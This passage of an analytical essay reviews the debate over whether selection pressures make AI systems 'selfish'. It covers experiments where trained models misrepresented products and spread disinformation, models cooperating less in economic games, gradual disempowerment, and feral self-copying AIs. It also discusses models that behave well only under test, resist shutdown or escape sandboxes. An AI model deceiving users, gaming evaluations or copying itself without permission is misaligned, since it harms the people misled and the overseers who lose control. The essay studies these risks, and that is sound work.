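| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
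| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behavior more often in social media posts. One sales pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave the death toll as 80, when the article said at least 78.

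The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. In their abstract, El and Zou report 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. They also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run where sales rose 6.3%, misrepresentation rose 5.7%.

Success and dishonesty did not always rise together. Qwen misrepresented products more often but won hardly any more sales, while Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. The figures are averages over all of a model's messages, so they don't show whether the dishonest messages were the ones that won. The test for disinformation was also broad, counting any number or quantitative claim missing from the source, even if it was true.

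The results also depended on the type of audience. In the main experiment, each simulated person had a short biography, and El and Zou's examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When they repeated the experiment with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the trained models still won more often. On average, misrepresentation and populism rose again, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

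El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to 38 real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This is close to the result with simulated customers. The human result is less certain than El and Zou's significance test implies, because the test treats every choice as independent even though each person made about two dozen. El and Zou asked people only which pitch they preferred, not whether it had misled them.

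The simulated market left out liability and reputation. Customers could not check a claim, return a product or avoid a seller that had lied to them before. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrication and note that US law already prohibits deceptive sales practices. Developers can also intervene. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they met no such barrier for sales or social media.

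The experiment gives modest support to the owner-serving sense of "selfish". A misleading pitch benefits the seller at the customer's expense. The model gets nothing that it could be said to want, and nothing in the results suggests an egoistic motive. Keeping the winning messages and discarding the others also resembles natural selection, so any feature that helped a message win was selfish in the gene's-eye sense, whether or not it was honest.

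A company could tell its agent to be truthful, train it to make sales, and profit from lies it had officially forbidden. Courts would therefore have reason to judge the company by what its agent does as well as by the instructions it wrote. This possibility complicates Hendrycks's contrast between the two instructions.

### Whose points is the model keeping?

Experiments with economic games seem to show selfishness in the models themselves. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

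Li and Shirado used a public goods game, in which four players each start with 100 points and choose whether to keep them or put them in a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and divide it equally. Contributing 100 points returns only 50 to the contributor, so a player always ends up with more by keeping them. But if everyone contributes, each ends up with 200 points, and if nobody does, each has only 100. Li and Shirado also used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to give the other 100 points, and the recipient gets double.

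The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

| Models compared | Public goods, ordinary | Public goods, reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, ordinary | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99 | 93 | 100 | 96 |

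The reasoning models cooperated less in every pair, but the gap was small for Claude, and DeepSeek's ordinary model rarely cooperated either. GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than their use of reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied how much reasoning GPT-4o did. In the public goods game, it cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly, but only 33% of the time when it had to work through 15 steps. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones.

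A reasoning model in Li and Shirado's experiment may have treated the game as a puzzle and worked out the best move for the player whose part it had been given, rather than become greedy through thinking. A model can't spend points, and these were its own only because Li and Shirado told it so, in phrases such as "You will earn the remaining points" and "Keep the 100 points for yourself". They did not tell the model to get as many points as it could, or what the points were for. In one trial, the steps GPT-4o wrote out ended with ensuring self-interest.

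The same choices look different if the points belong to someone else. In another game, a player with 100 points decides how many to give to a partner who has none. GPT-4o gave away half in 99 of 100 trials. If the points had been a client's money, we would call giving away half a breach of duty rather than generosity, and a model that kept everything would have been loyal.

Researchers could test this by telling a model in different trials that its points will go to a client, to a charity or to nobody. If it kept as many points for a client as for "itself", the most likely explanation would be that it serves whatever position it is given. GPT-4o's shifting preferences in the naming experiments by Lehr and colleagues would fit that explanation.

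An agent that plays for its own side's points doesn't always serve that side well. Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points and sharing in what GPT-4o contributed. But GPT-4o then began to contribute less. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. A company might therefore profit from a tough negotiating agent at first but lose out once its competitors had one too.

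### Losing influence to AIs that do as they are told

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar logic to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if AIs do what their owners ask.

The argument starts with two reasons these institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the institutions depend on people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this dependence because we have never seen it disappear. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

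If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will need people less. Each change may seem reasonable, as when a company automates its accounts to reduce costs or a government automates tax collection to reduce errors. Those that refuse fall behind competitors that automate. Together, these changes could produce a society that people no longer direct, even though each AI "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

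Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to make losses in others more likely. For example, companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby against limits on it. Some remedies also carry risks. If a government taxes AI companies to pay an income to people who have lost their jobs, those people come to rely on the government for income, while it no longer needs their taxes.

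None of this requires a selfish AI. If every AI were like the landlord's agent, with no wish to survive and no loyalty to its copies, companies would still have the same reasons to replace people, and those that did would still gain an advantage. Hendrycks's premise that competition shapes AI development therefore matters to this argument, but his premise that selection produces selfishness does not.

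The owners don't have to be especially selfish either. A charity that automates its offices to feed more people also makes human work a little less necessary. The harm comes from many such decisions combined, much as four players who each make the best move for themselves leave one another worse off.

Making AIs more obedient could even increase the danger. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials sometimes refuse orders they think are wrong. Kulveit and colleagues think this discretion helps keep governments tied to human values. A government with perfectly obedient AI soldiers would not have to worry about its soldiers refusing.

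The main objection is that obedient AIs would leave somebody in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence to a few business executives, officials and owners of capital. But it finds little reason to think that the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would also lose control, unless their AIs stopped doing what they wanted.

In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a defender of the argument replies that AIs could represent everyone faithfully and still fail to solve collective action problems, in which each side acts sensibly but all end up worse off. If several states in an arms race each had a loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make the most binding threats. The defender is unsure which would happen and thinks it depends on whether such problems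 become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

Li and Shirado's results slightly support the pessimistic answer, since models that reasoned more cooperated less. But the players in their games could not talk to one another or sign agreements, which is most of what diplomats do.

The reply shows how leaders could lose control of events, but not that they would lose it to AIs. A president caught in an arms race may be unable to stop it and still have enormous power at home. The objection is therefore a good one to the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered. Even if it is right, a few people with obedient AIs could end up making the decisions, which is little comfort to everyone else.

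Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues imagine a society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that they describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people would interpret what was happening, organize against it and come into conflict over it, which could slow or reverse the process.

This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the problem and whether governments, markets and culture could keep one another in check. They answer that all three would face similar pressure to replace people. Still, Jedlička is right that their scenario contains little conflict. The effect of resistance would depend on its timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so workers would have the most bargaining power before AI could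 do their jobs. But at that point they would have lost little and would have the least reason to strike.

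## Whether people or the systems themselves control copying

The landlord's agent, the sales models and the claims-processing service all spread because people decide to use them, so people have some influence over which traits become common. An AI that copied itself onto other computers without permission could spread even if everyone wanted it gone.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich borrow a distinction from animal breeding. They call selection domesticated when people decide which variants to copy, and feral when systems copy themselves and nobody decides which survive. Biologists usually judge domestication the same way, by who controls an animal's reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated, because many roam freely and most choose their own mates.

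### What breeders select for

In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin discussed breeding before introducing natural selection. Some breeders select methodically, with a particular result in mind. Others keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to, which Darwin called unconscious selection. He then argued that nature could produce similar changes without anyone choosing.

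Lewontin's three conditions cover all of these cases. Dogs, for example, vary in temperament, puppies tend to take after their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have used this process to make many breeds meek and obedient. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or prevent it from breeding, so aggression toward humans lowers a dog's fitness.

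Their main objection to Hendrycks rests on this. He uses the minimal conditions to show that natural selection will act on AI, but lions and cuckoos became selfish under a narrower kind of selection, in which nobody chose which animals bred. In his teaching slides, Hendrycks writes that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection", meaning that AIs will to some extent have goals people don't want. But breeding gentler spaniels also counts as natural selection under the minimal definition, and it brings the dogs closer to what people want.

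The objection shows that selfishness doesn't follow directly from the three conditions. The example of dogs is weaker evidence about motives, because an obedient dog still looks for food and avoids pain, even though breeders changed how dogs treat people. But dogs inherited those drives from wolves. It helps Boudry and Friederich's case that AI models have no wild ancestors, since developers don't have to remove an existing survival instinct.

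AI also evolves less gradually than dogs do. Engineers can foresee some effects of a change, redesign a system from scratch, or borrow an idea from a rival's model. Boudry and Friederich argue that each of these makes the process less typical of Darwinian evolution, but they consider who does the selecting more important. Even if changes to a model were random, people could keep only the versions they liked.

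They warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", because the result depends on what the breeder wants. If an army copies whichever AI kills most effectively, it may have complete control over the AI's reproduction, and the result will still be lethal. Dog breeders have also produced aggressive breeds, such as the American Bully XL, which can be dangerous even to its owner.

### When competition chooses for the breeder

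Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding in an appendix to his 2023 paper. He argues that the distinction between artificial and natural selection has little "theoretical importance" because competition determines what people select. A racehorse breeder may prefer calm horses, but one who breeds for calm and ignores speed will soon have no buyers. Similarly, a company that would go bankrupt using a scrupulous agent has little choice about which agent to use.

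Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete for passengers, and flying has become much safer because of better engineering, regulation and customers' concern about crashes. Poor security can put an airline out of business. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

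Their other example is nuclear power. It now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting accidents and waste, although early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Some analysts think its safety rules are now excessive.

These cases refute the idea that competition always makes a technology more dangerous. They are less useful for predicting whether competition will make AI safer or more dangerous, because the pressure for safety came from people with both a reason and the power to demand it. Airline passengers are customers who risk dying in a crash. A reactor accident also harms people who never bought the electricity, so nuclear safety depends more on governments. A company that uses an AI to cheat outsiders may have no dissatisfied customers, and its government may not know what to look for.

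Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a general-purpose AI can go wrong in many more ways than a nuclear reactor, whose regulators can concentrate on known failures such as a loss of coolant. They also acknowledge that engineers understand large AI models less well than reactors. They compare AI developers to plant breeders before modern genetics, who could see a plant's traits but not what caused them. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

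They don't think either difficulty would make AIs selfish. Wide use exposes a model to many tests and rules, and breeders can select for docility without understanding its genetic basis. This argument is reasonable if people can recognize docility. If a model behaves well only during tests, developers will be selecting for good test behavior, which may differ from what they want.

### Cowen's request for a model

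In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had drawn such extreme conclusions without a formal model. Cowen noted that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, and that Hendrycks was publicly putting the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen suggested two things a model should include.

He argued that people will, at least at first, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and gave the example of users preferring GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that everyone would want ruthless AIs, since most of us don't look for ruthless employees, though he conceded this might depend on the job.

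Cowen's other point was that people could use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results. In the standard theory, an agent that doesn't mind risk can take on all the gains and losses from its work, so it has every reason to do what its employer would want. An agent that dislikes risk needs some protection from bad luck, which weakens its incentive to work hard. Cowen added that if AIs shirked completely, people might stop investing in them.

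Contracts can influence an AI only if it responds to rewards, whereas selection doesn't require this. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents did not know they were being paid, but the payment rule still changed the population. A contract that served the employer perfectly would also do nothing for outsiders, since an agent with a share of the profits from a fraud has more reason to commit it.

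Cowen's suggestion about pleasing people is easier to put into a simple model. Suppose that people make *h* copies of an honest AI, and that a deceptive version earns its owners more money, which raises demand for it by a proportion *g*. People detect some of the deception and refuse a proportion *d* of the copies they would otherwise have made. The deceptive version also makes *m* copies of itself without permission, while the honest one makes none. The deceptive version spreads faster if

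$$h(1+g)(1-d)+m > h$$

In the table below, people make ten copies of the honest version.

| Situation | Extra demand (*g*) | Copies refused (*d*) | Unauthorized copies (*m*) | Total copies of the deceptive version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deception brings no profit | 0% | 30% | 0 | 7 |
| Deception pays and people seldom detect it | 50% | 20% | 0 | 12 |
| Deception pays but people often detect it | 50% | 40% | 0 | 9 |
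| The same, with some self-copying | 50% | 40% | 2 | 11 |

The deceptive version wins in the second row even though people make every copy, so domesticated selection can favor deception if deception is profitable enough. Hendrycks worries about this situation. Boudry and Friederich expect deception to be unprofitable or easy enough to detect that honest systems win. In the last row, two unauthorized copies reverse the result, although people still make the other nine of the eleven.

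The model leaves out a lot, including changes in *g* and *d* over time, and researchers have since built more detailed ones. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris replaces the random mutations of biological models with deliberate design by earlier AIs. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gives each belief in a population of AI models two values, one for how well it does on an alignment test and one for its real effects. If people select only on the test, a harmful belief that scores well can spread.

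### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, the April 2026 PNAS paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make much the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich. The paper concerns AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In what it calls breeder scenarios, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises in open environments without anyone imposing it.

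Computer scientists have experimented with both breeding and ecosystems. Since the 1960s they have bred solutions to problems using genetic algorithms, which generate many candidates, keep the best and vary them again. Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, is closer to an ecosystem. Its programs compete for memory and processing time, and they have evolved parasites, and parasites of those parasites, without anyone planning it. The researchers kept the programs in a closed environment.

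According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues accept that catastrophe would be less likely if people had the kind of control over AI that breeders have, but they doubt that people can keep it. Boudry quotes and answers their objections to his and Friederich's argument.

Their main objection is that people will select AI for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Farmers, by contrast, breed cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait makes an animal harder to control. Boudry replies, with his example of the chess computers, that greater capacity doesn't bring a desire to escape.

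That reply addresses motives, but the objection is largely about ability. A more capable AI may be better at noticing when developers are testing it, or at finding profitable misconduct that its owner overlooks. That would lower *d* in the model above, and deceptive systems could begin to spread even if none of them wanted to escape. But Boudry is right that ability alone doesn't determine the direction of selection. Capable systems can also help people detect deception, which would raise *d*.

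Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralized control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, companies and competitors can all copy and modify it. Müller and colleagues say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers and dog owners made many separate choices, often without a plan, and produced a great variety of crops and dogs. He thinks AIs are less likely to all evolve in one dangerous direction if many different people select them.

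This is a good answer to the claim that open models are already under feral selection. It is less reassuring about accidents, because one careless person could release a self-copying system even if a million others selected for docility. The people doing the selecting also won't always want different things. If nearly all of them want an agent that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, they may favor agents that also persist in getting around safeguards.

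Several groups may also select among versions of a model before it reaches the public. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then prefer versions that hold users' attention or evade content filters, and criminals may prefer versions that are good at attacking computers. Müller and colleagues conclude that later stages of selection can "reintroduce 'selfish' traits". Boudry accepts that this could do real harm, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. But he denies that it is blind evolution, because people are still choosing the traits they want and the harm comes from their intentions.

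He is right about that, but in saying so he concedes most of the practical point. Domestication by a responsible developer protects people only if later users don't undo it, and a person harmed by a criminal's AI is no better off because a human bred it for that purpose.

### Failures too rare to test for

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that people can evaluate complex AIs only by their outward behavior, as breeders judge an animal by its appearance and temperament. They argue that such testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A simple calculation supports this. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, but ten million uses would produce about 100 failures.

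Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That shows the method can succeed, but not that it is safe enough for AI. A bad-tempered dog can bite only the people near it, while every copy of a faulty model has the same fault, and customers may install a million copies before anyone notices.

Still, the fact that a rare failure goes undetected doesn't mean that selection favors it. The failure may be copied along with traits that people chose, like the disease gene in a puppy chosen for its face. The calculation gives developers good reason to test more carefully and limit what a new model can do, but it doesn't show that models are becoming more selfish.

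### Two sides, several meanings

Boudry and his critics disagree partly because they apply "selfish" to different things. Boudry and Friederich mainly argue against the prediction that AIs will seek dominance and value their own survival unconditionally. A model that a platform breeds to hold people's attention doesn't contradict their argument, because it may have no self-interested goals. Müller and colleagues call attention-holding and filter evasion "selfish" because these traits help a system spread, often while serving its user at someone else's expense. A model can be selfish in this sense without seeking dominance or valuing its own survival unconditionally.

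Müller and colleagues sometimes move closer to the gene's-eye sense of "selfish", for example by asking "who was controlling whom" when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry objects that such language adds nothing, as he and Friederich did about cocker spaniels. Cannabis supports his critics better than spaniels do, because buyers can become dependent on it. Even so, "addictive" describes the danger more precisely than "selfish" and doesn't suggest that the plant has a plan.

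The same difficulty affects Müller and colleagues' argument that deception gives AIs leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry replies that real deception must serve the deceiver's interests. A moth whose wings mimic something else can deceive without conscious intention, because the mimicry helps its genes spread. He argues that a deployed language model has no comparable stake, since its future copying does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

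This is in tension with Boudry's view that retraining makes deception harmful to a model's fitness. How widely a model spreads does depend on how it behaves in use, through user ratings, sales and the choice of which model to develop further. Boudry can still say that no current model deceives people out of a desire to survive, but that is a separate question from whether deception increases a model's fitness.

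### What would happen if AIs went feral

Both sides agree that selection among AIs would be dangerous if humans did not supervise it. Boudry and Friederich accept that if AIs competed this way for computing power and money over many generations, selection could favor those that sought dominance and resisted shutdown. They cite a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a huge robot factory and lets millions of robots fight for control of it. The winners reproduce, and the robots become steadily smarter and deadlier.

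Müller and colleagues warn that attempts to remove feral AIs could make the survivors harder to remove, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose that 1,000 feral systems are running, ten of which are hard to detect. A cleanup removes 99% of the easily detected systems but only 20% of the others, leaving about ten that are easy to detect and eight that are hard to detect. The hard-to-detect systems have gone from 1% of the population to nearly half. If the survivors then doubled six times, there would again be more than 1,000 systems, and the next cleanup would be much less effective.

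The first cleanup was still worth doing, because it removed 98% of the systems and gave defenders time. Boudry expects a long arms race of this kind, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that docile AIs could help people hunt down feral ones. He thinks human extinction would require a feral AI to improve too fast for anyone to respond.

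The comparison with parasites is weaker than it looks, because a parasite that kills its last host dies too, while an AI that could maintain its own computers and power supply would not depend on people in that way. Boudry himself mentions an exception to his pattern, which is that humans drove several large animal species to extinction. He answers that those animals had no intelligent allies, while people would have domesticated AIs on their side. That is an advantage, provided the domesticated AIs are at least as capable as the feral ones and remain loyal.

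People could also lose control of copying without selection becoming blind. Boudry and Friederich suggest that advanced AIs could plan their own evolution, choosing which features to keep in their successors. They ask why a superintelligent system would rely on clumsy trial and error when it could design its successors directly.

Having AIs design their own successors would rule out blind evolution only if they could choose the designs without competitive pressure. If many AIs were competing, those that designed successors for rapid expansion might displace the rest, just as Hendrycks expects ruthless companies to displace cautious ones. A single system with no rivals could avoid that pressure, but people would then depend entirely on its goals.

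### Who controls copying now

When Boudry and Friederich wrote their paper, they saw no sign that AI had escaped domestication. People decided which systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

Experiments have since shown that some systems can copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt, and a 2026 experiment in which language models made unauthorized copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They say this ability did not come from evolution, but they worry that it removes an obstacle to an ecosystem scenario and that models are improving quickly.

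Feral selection requires more than a successful copy. The copy has to find computing power, keep running and make further copies before anyone removes it. The copies also have to differ in ways that later copies inherit. An exact duplicate of a model's weights provides no variation, and Boudry and Friederich note that this lack of variation is why most computer viruses don't evolve.

Variation might be easy to supply, though. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, reworded instructions were enough for the population to adapt. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final population descended from one of the original 20. An AI that could copy itself could presumably rewrite its instructions too. But the researchers' program did all the copying and removed the bankrupt agents, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can sustain a population on their own.

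One reader of *What Does AI Want?* argued in a comment that the July attack on Hugging Face had already erased the boundary between domesticated and feral AI, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated test environment. The attack was a serious loss of control, but it would be an example of feral selection only if the agents had also left a line of varied copies, some of which spread better than others.

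Developers also give up control over copying when they publish a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep copying and changing the model, and the developer can't recall it. Laufer and colleagues traced 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, which suggests how widely people now share this work. The number isn't evidence of self-copying, since people can upload all of those models themselves, but sharing on this scale makes strict central control hard to imagine. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralized, "absolute and complete", which is hard to reconcile with letting anyone download a model.

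AI systems are also taking over some of the design of AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine, described by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version of it, and tests the result. Because better coding agents can also make better changes to themselves, Müller and colleagues think the method is gradually moving toward an ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that people chose the two sets of coding problems that largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right that the selection is still domesticated, but the machine shows that people can hand over the design of new variants while keeping control of selection. They would lose more control if they also let AIs choose the tests.

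Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can measure it. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model contains what evolution requires. The same model could get very different results in different systems. A company that runs it on its own servers can switch it off, but an agent built on a downloaded copy might have access to its own weights, a budget and rented computers.

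Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that precaution can itself do harm, as when countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Yet he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. This would sacrifice few benefits, since most customers have no use for an AI that copies itself without permission. A ban on publishing weights would deprive researchers and small companies of much more, so it needs stronger evidence than the possibility of feral selection.

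## Where the meaning shifts and what each claim needs

Like Boudry's critics, Hendrycks uses "selfish" in more than one sense. He defines it to exclude any claim about intent, but he writes in his introduction that selfish AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans".

### How Hendrycks uses the word

Hendrycks defines selfishness as "egoistic or nepotistic behavior which increases propagation, often at the expense of others", and altruism as behavior that increases the propagation of others. The word "often" makes harm optional, so an AI that spreads by pleasing everybody counts as selfish. In his teaching slides, Hendrycks leaves out "often", which makes harm a requirement and excludes that AI.

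The paper's definitions of selfishness and altruism also overlap. Suppose a coding agent publishes a tool, other agents adopt it, and all of them win more customers. The agent has increased its own propagation and that of others, so it counts as both selfish and altruistic. In Hamilton's table, mutual benefit is a separate category, so this overlap doesn't occur.

In an appendix, Hendrycks calls his focus on propagation rather than wellbeing an "information-centered view". In his slides, he suggests measuring propagation by the volume of space and time the information occupies. A million idle copies of a model on backup disks would score well by that measure without affecting anyone.

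According to the same appendix, selfishness doesn't imply collusion, power-seeking or self-preservation. An agent that hoards resources may do worse than one that uses them to create offspring. An agent may also do better by varying its offspring, because a rival could exploit any weakness shared by identical copies. It may also sacrifice itself to save its offspring. These possibilities all fit the gene's-eye sense of "selfish", in which only the spread of the information matters.

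But in Hendrycks's opening story, selfish agents manipulate their overseers, gather power and persuade people never to switch them off. He can reply that these strategies usually help an AI spread. Each of those claims would then be a prediction about a particular environment and would need its own evidence. Calling an AI selfish in the appendix's sense doesn't establish any of them.

His list of examples is just as varied:

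| Hendrycks's example | What spreads | Who may lose | Sense that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI pretends to be good until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goals | The AI | Anyone those goals harm | Behavioral selfishness, with a hidden goal that may or may not be egoistic |
| An AI says "ouch" or begs people not to turn it off | The AI | Perhaps nobody | Replicator selfishness |
| A technology removes the controls that help users cut down | The technology | Its users | Behavioral selfishness and owner-serving conduct |
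| An AI helps create a company or infrastructure that eventually only AIs can run | AIs in general | People who lose oversight | Lineage selfishness at most |
| An AI helps people develop a better AI that is harder to interpret | The new AI | People who lose oversight | Lineage selfishness at most |

The strangest example is the AI that is harder to interpret, meaning people can't easily work out how it reaches its decisions. The AI that helped build it may be replaced by it, and by Hamilton's standard the older AI would then have behaved altruistically toward its successor. Hendrycks also writes that the new AI "happens" to be less interpretable. People copy it because it performs well, and its opacity gets copied too, like the disease gene in the puppy with the sweet face.

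Hendrycks is more careful with the word "deception" than with "selfish". In his slides, he distinguishes camouflage, which is built into an animal, from tricks it learns by trial and error and from lies that depend on understanding what someone else believes. A moth can deceive without a mind, though a chimpanzee needs one to do so. He states that selfishness is a matter of behavior and not intent, but he doesn't separate its levels in the same way.

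### The argument with its senses marked

The table breaks the argument into steps and gives the sense of "selfish" that each one needs.

| Step | Sense needed | Support that Hendrycks gives |
|---|---|---|
| Competition favors AIs whose features help them spread | Replicator selfishness | Lewontin's conditions |
| Natural selection often favors animals that harm others | Behavioral selfishness | Lions, cuckoos and parasites |
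| Competition will favor AIs that harm people | Behavioral selfishness | The animals, and a history of weakening safety |
| The winning AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with people | Egoistic motive, on the natural reading | None beyond the claim that they will be selfish |
| AIs will side with one another against people | Lineage selfishness, plus hostility | AIs resemble one another more than they resemble people |
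| AIs will take power from people | Egoistic motive, if they want power for themselves | Competition to delegate, and AIs' greater intelligence |

In the paper's introduction, Hendrycks moves from selfishness to motivation with the phrase "In other words", as if he were only restating his conclusion. "No motivation to cooperate" is ambiguous. A pocket calculator has no motivation to cooperate with anyone, but it does what people ask. If Hendrycks means only that AIs won't care about people, his conclusion could be true of very useful machines. If he means that AIs will pursue interests of their own and see no benefit in working with people, he is describing their motives, which his definition doesn't cover.

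In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks moves from minimal to blind natural selection, which they call a "semantic shift." Their objection is about the term "natural selection," so correcting the shift would not settle what "selfish" means. Tierra's parasites, for example, evolved under blind selection without wanting anything.

### From spreading to harming people

Competition favors harmful AIs only if the more harmful ones are copied more, which is a positive covariance in the Price equation. Hendrycks's main evidence for this is historical. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself. It could learn other games too, but its decisions were much harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities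 that their developers had not expected. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had gotten it to give instructions for building a bomb.

Hendrycks concludes that developers keep giving up control in return for performance. The history supports a link between performance and opacity, but an opaque system, such as a chess program that nobody understands, can be harmless. Great damage can also come from a simple rule that everyone understands, such as an insurer's rule to reject every claim from a customer who can't afford a lawyer. Opacity is a good reason to worry because it makes harm harder to notice and correct, but it isn't evidence that the more harmful of two opaque models will sell better.

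Boudry cites evidence for the opposite trend. The writer Will Rinehart argues that AI companies are competing to improve alignment, because the pressure to release new models also gives them a reason to build tools that make models behave as people want. Newer models do score better on alignment tests.

Test scores are indirect evidence too, as one of Hendrycks's examples shows. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them pollute more on the road. A government that chose cars by their test results would have favored that software along with cleaner engines. Higher alignment scores could likewise reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

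A more direct study would follow many versions of an agent in one market. Researchers would record how much each version cost outsiders, such as through fraud losses or compensation claims, and how many copies were running a year later. If the costlier versions had multiplied faster, the researchers would have found Hendrycks's covariance in that market, though they would have missed any harm that nobody reported.

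### From harmful conduct to selfish motives

*The Selfish Machine* opens with a prediction by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that if people program advanced AIs incorrectly, natural selection will favor "those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". The prediction shifts from whether a system survives to what it cares about. Selection can favor an AI that survives without favoring one that values survival, since many other goals could lead to the same behavior. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect an egoistic motive in particular.

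AIs can behave badly without putting their own survival first. Hendrycks describes a boat-racing game in which an AI learned to circle the same three targets for points instead of finishing the race. It crashed into other boats and set itself on fire, which an AI that prioritized its survival would presumably have avoided.

Hendrycks argues that very intelligent AIs may not become moral even if they know what is right, because selfish motivations often outweigh moral ones in humans and might do so in AIs. This comparison works only if AIs have selfish motivations, which his definition of "selfish" doesn't establish.

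Hendrycks offers one explanation of how a motive could evolve, which he calls fitness convergence. Suppose some AIs can edit their own code and therefore their own values. An AI that values beauty or friendship will spend effort on them, while an AI that values only its own fitness will put all its effort into spreading. Hendrycks argues that, over time, competition will eliminate every value except fitness.

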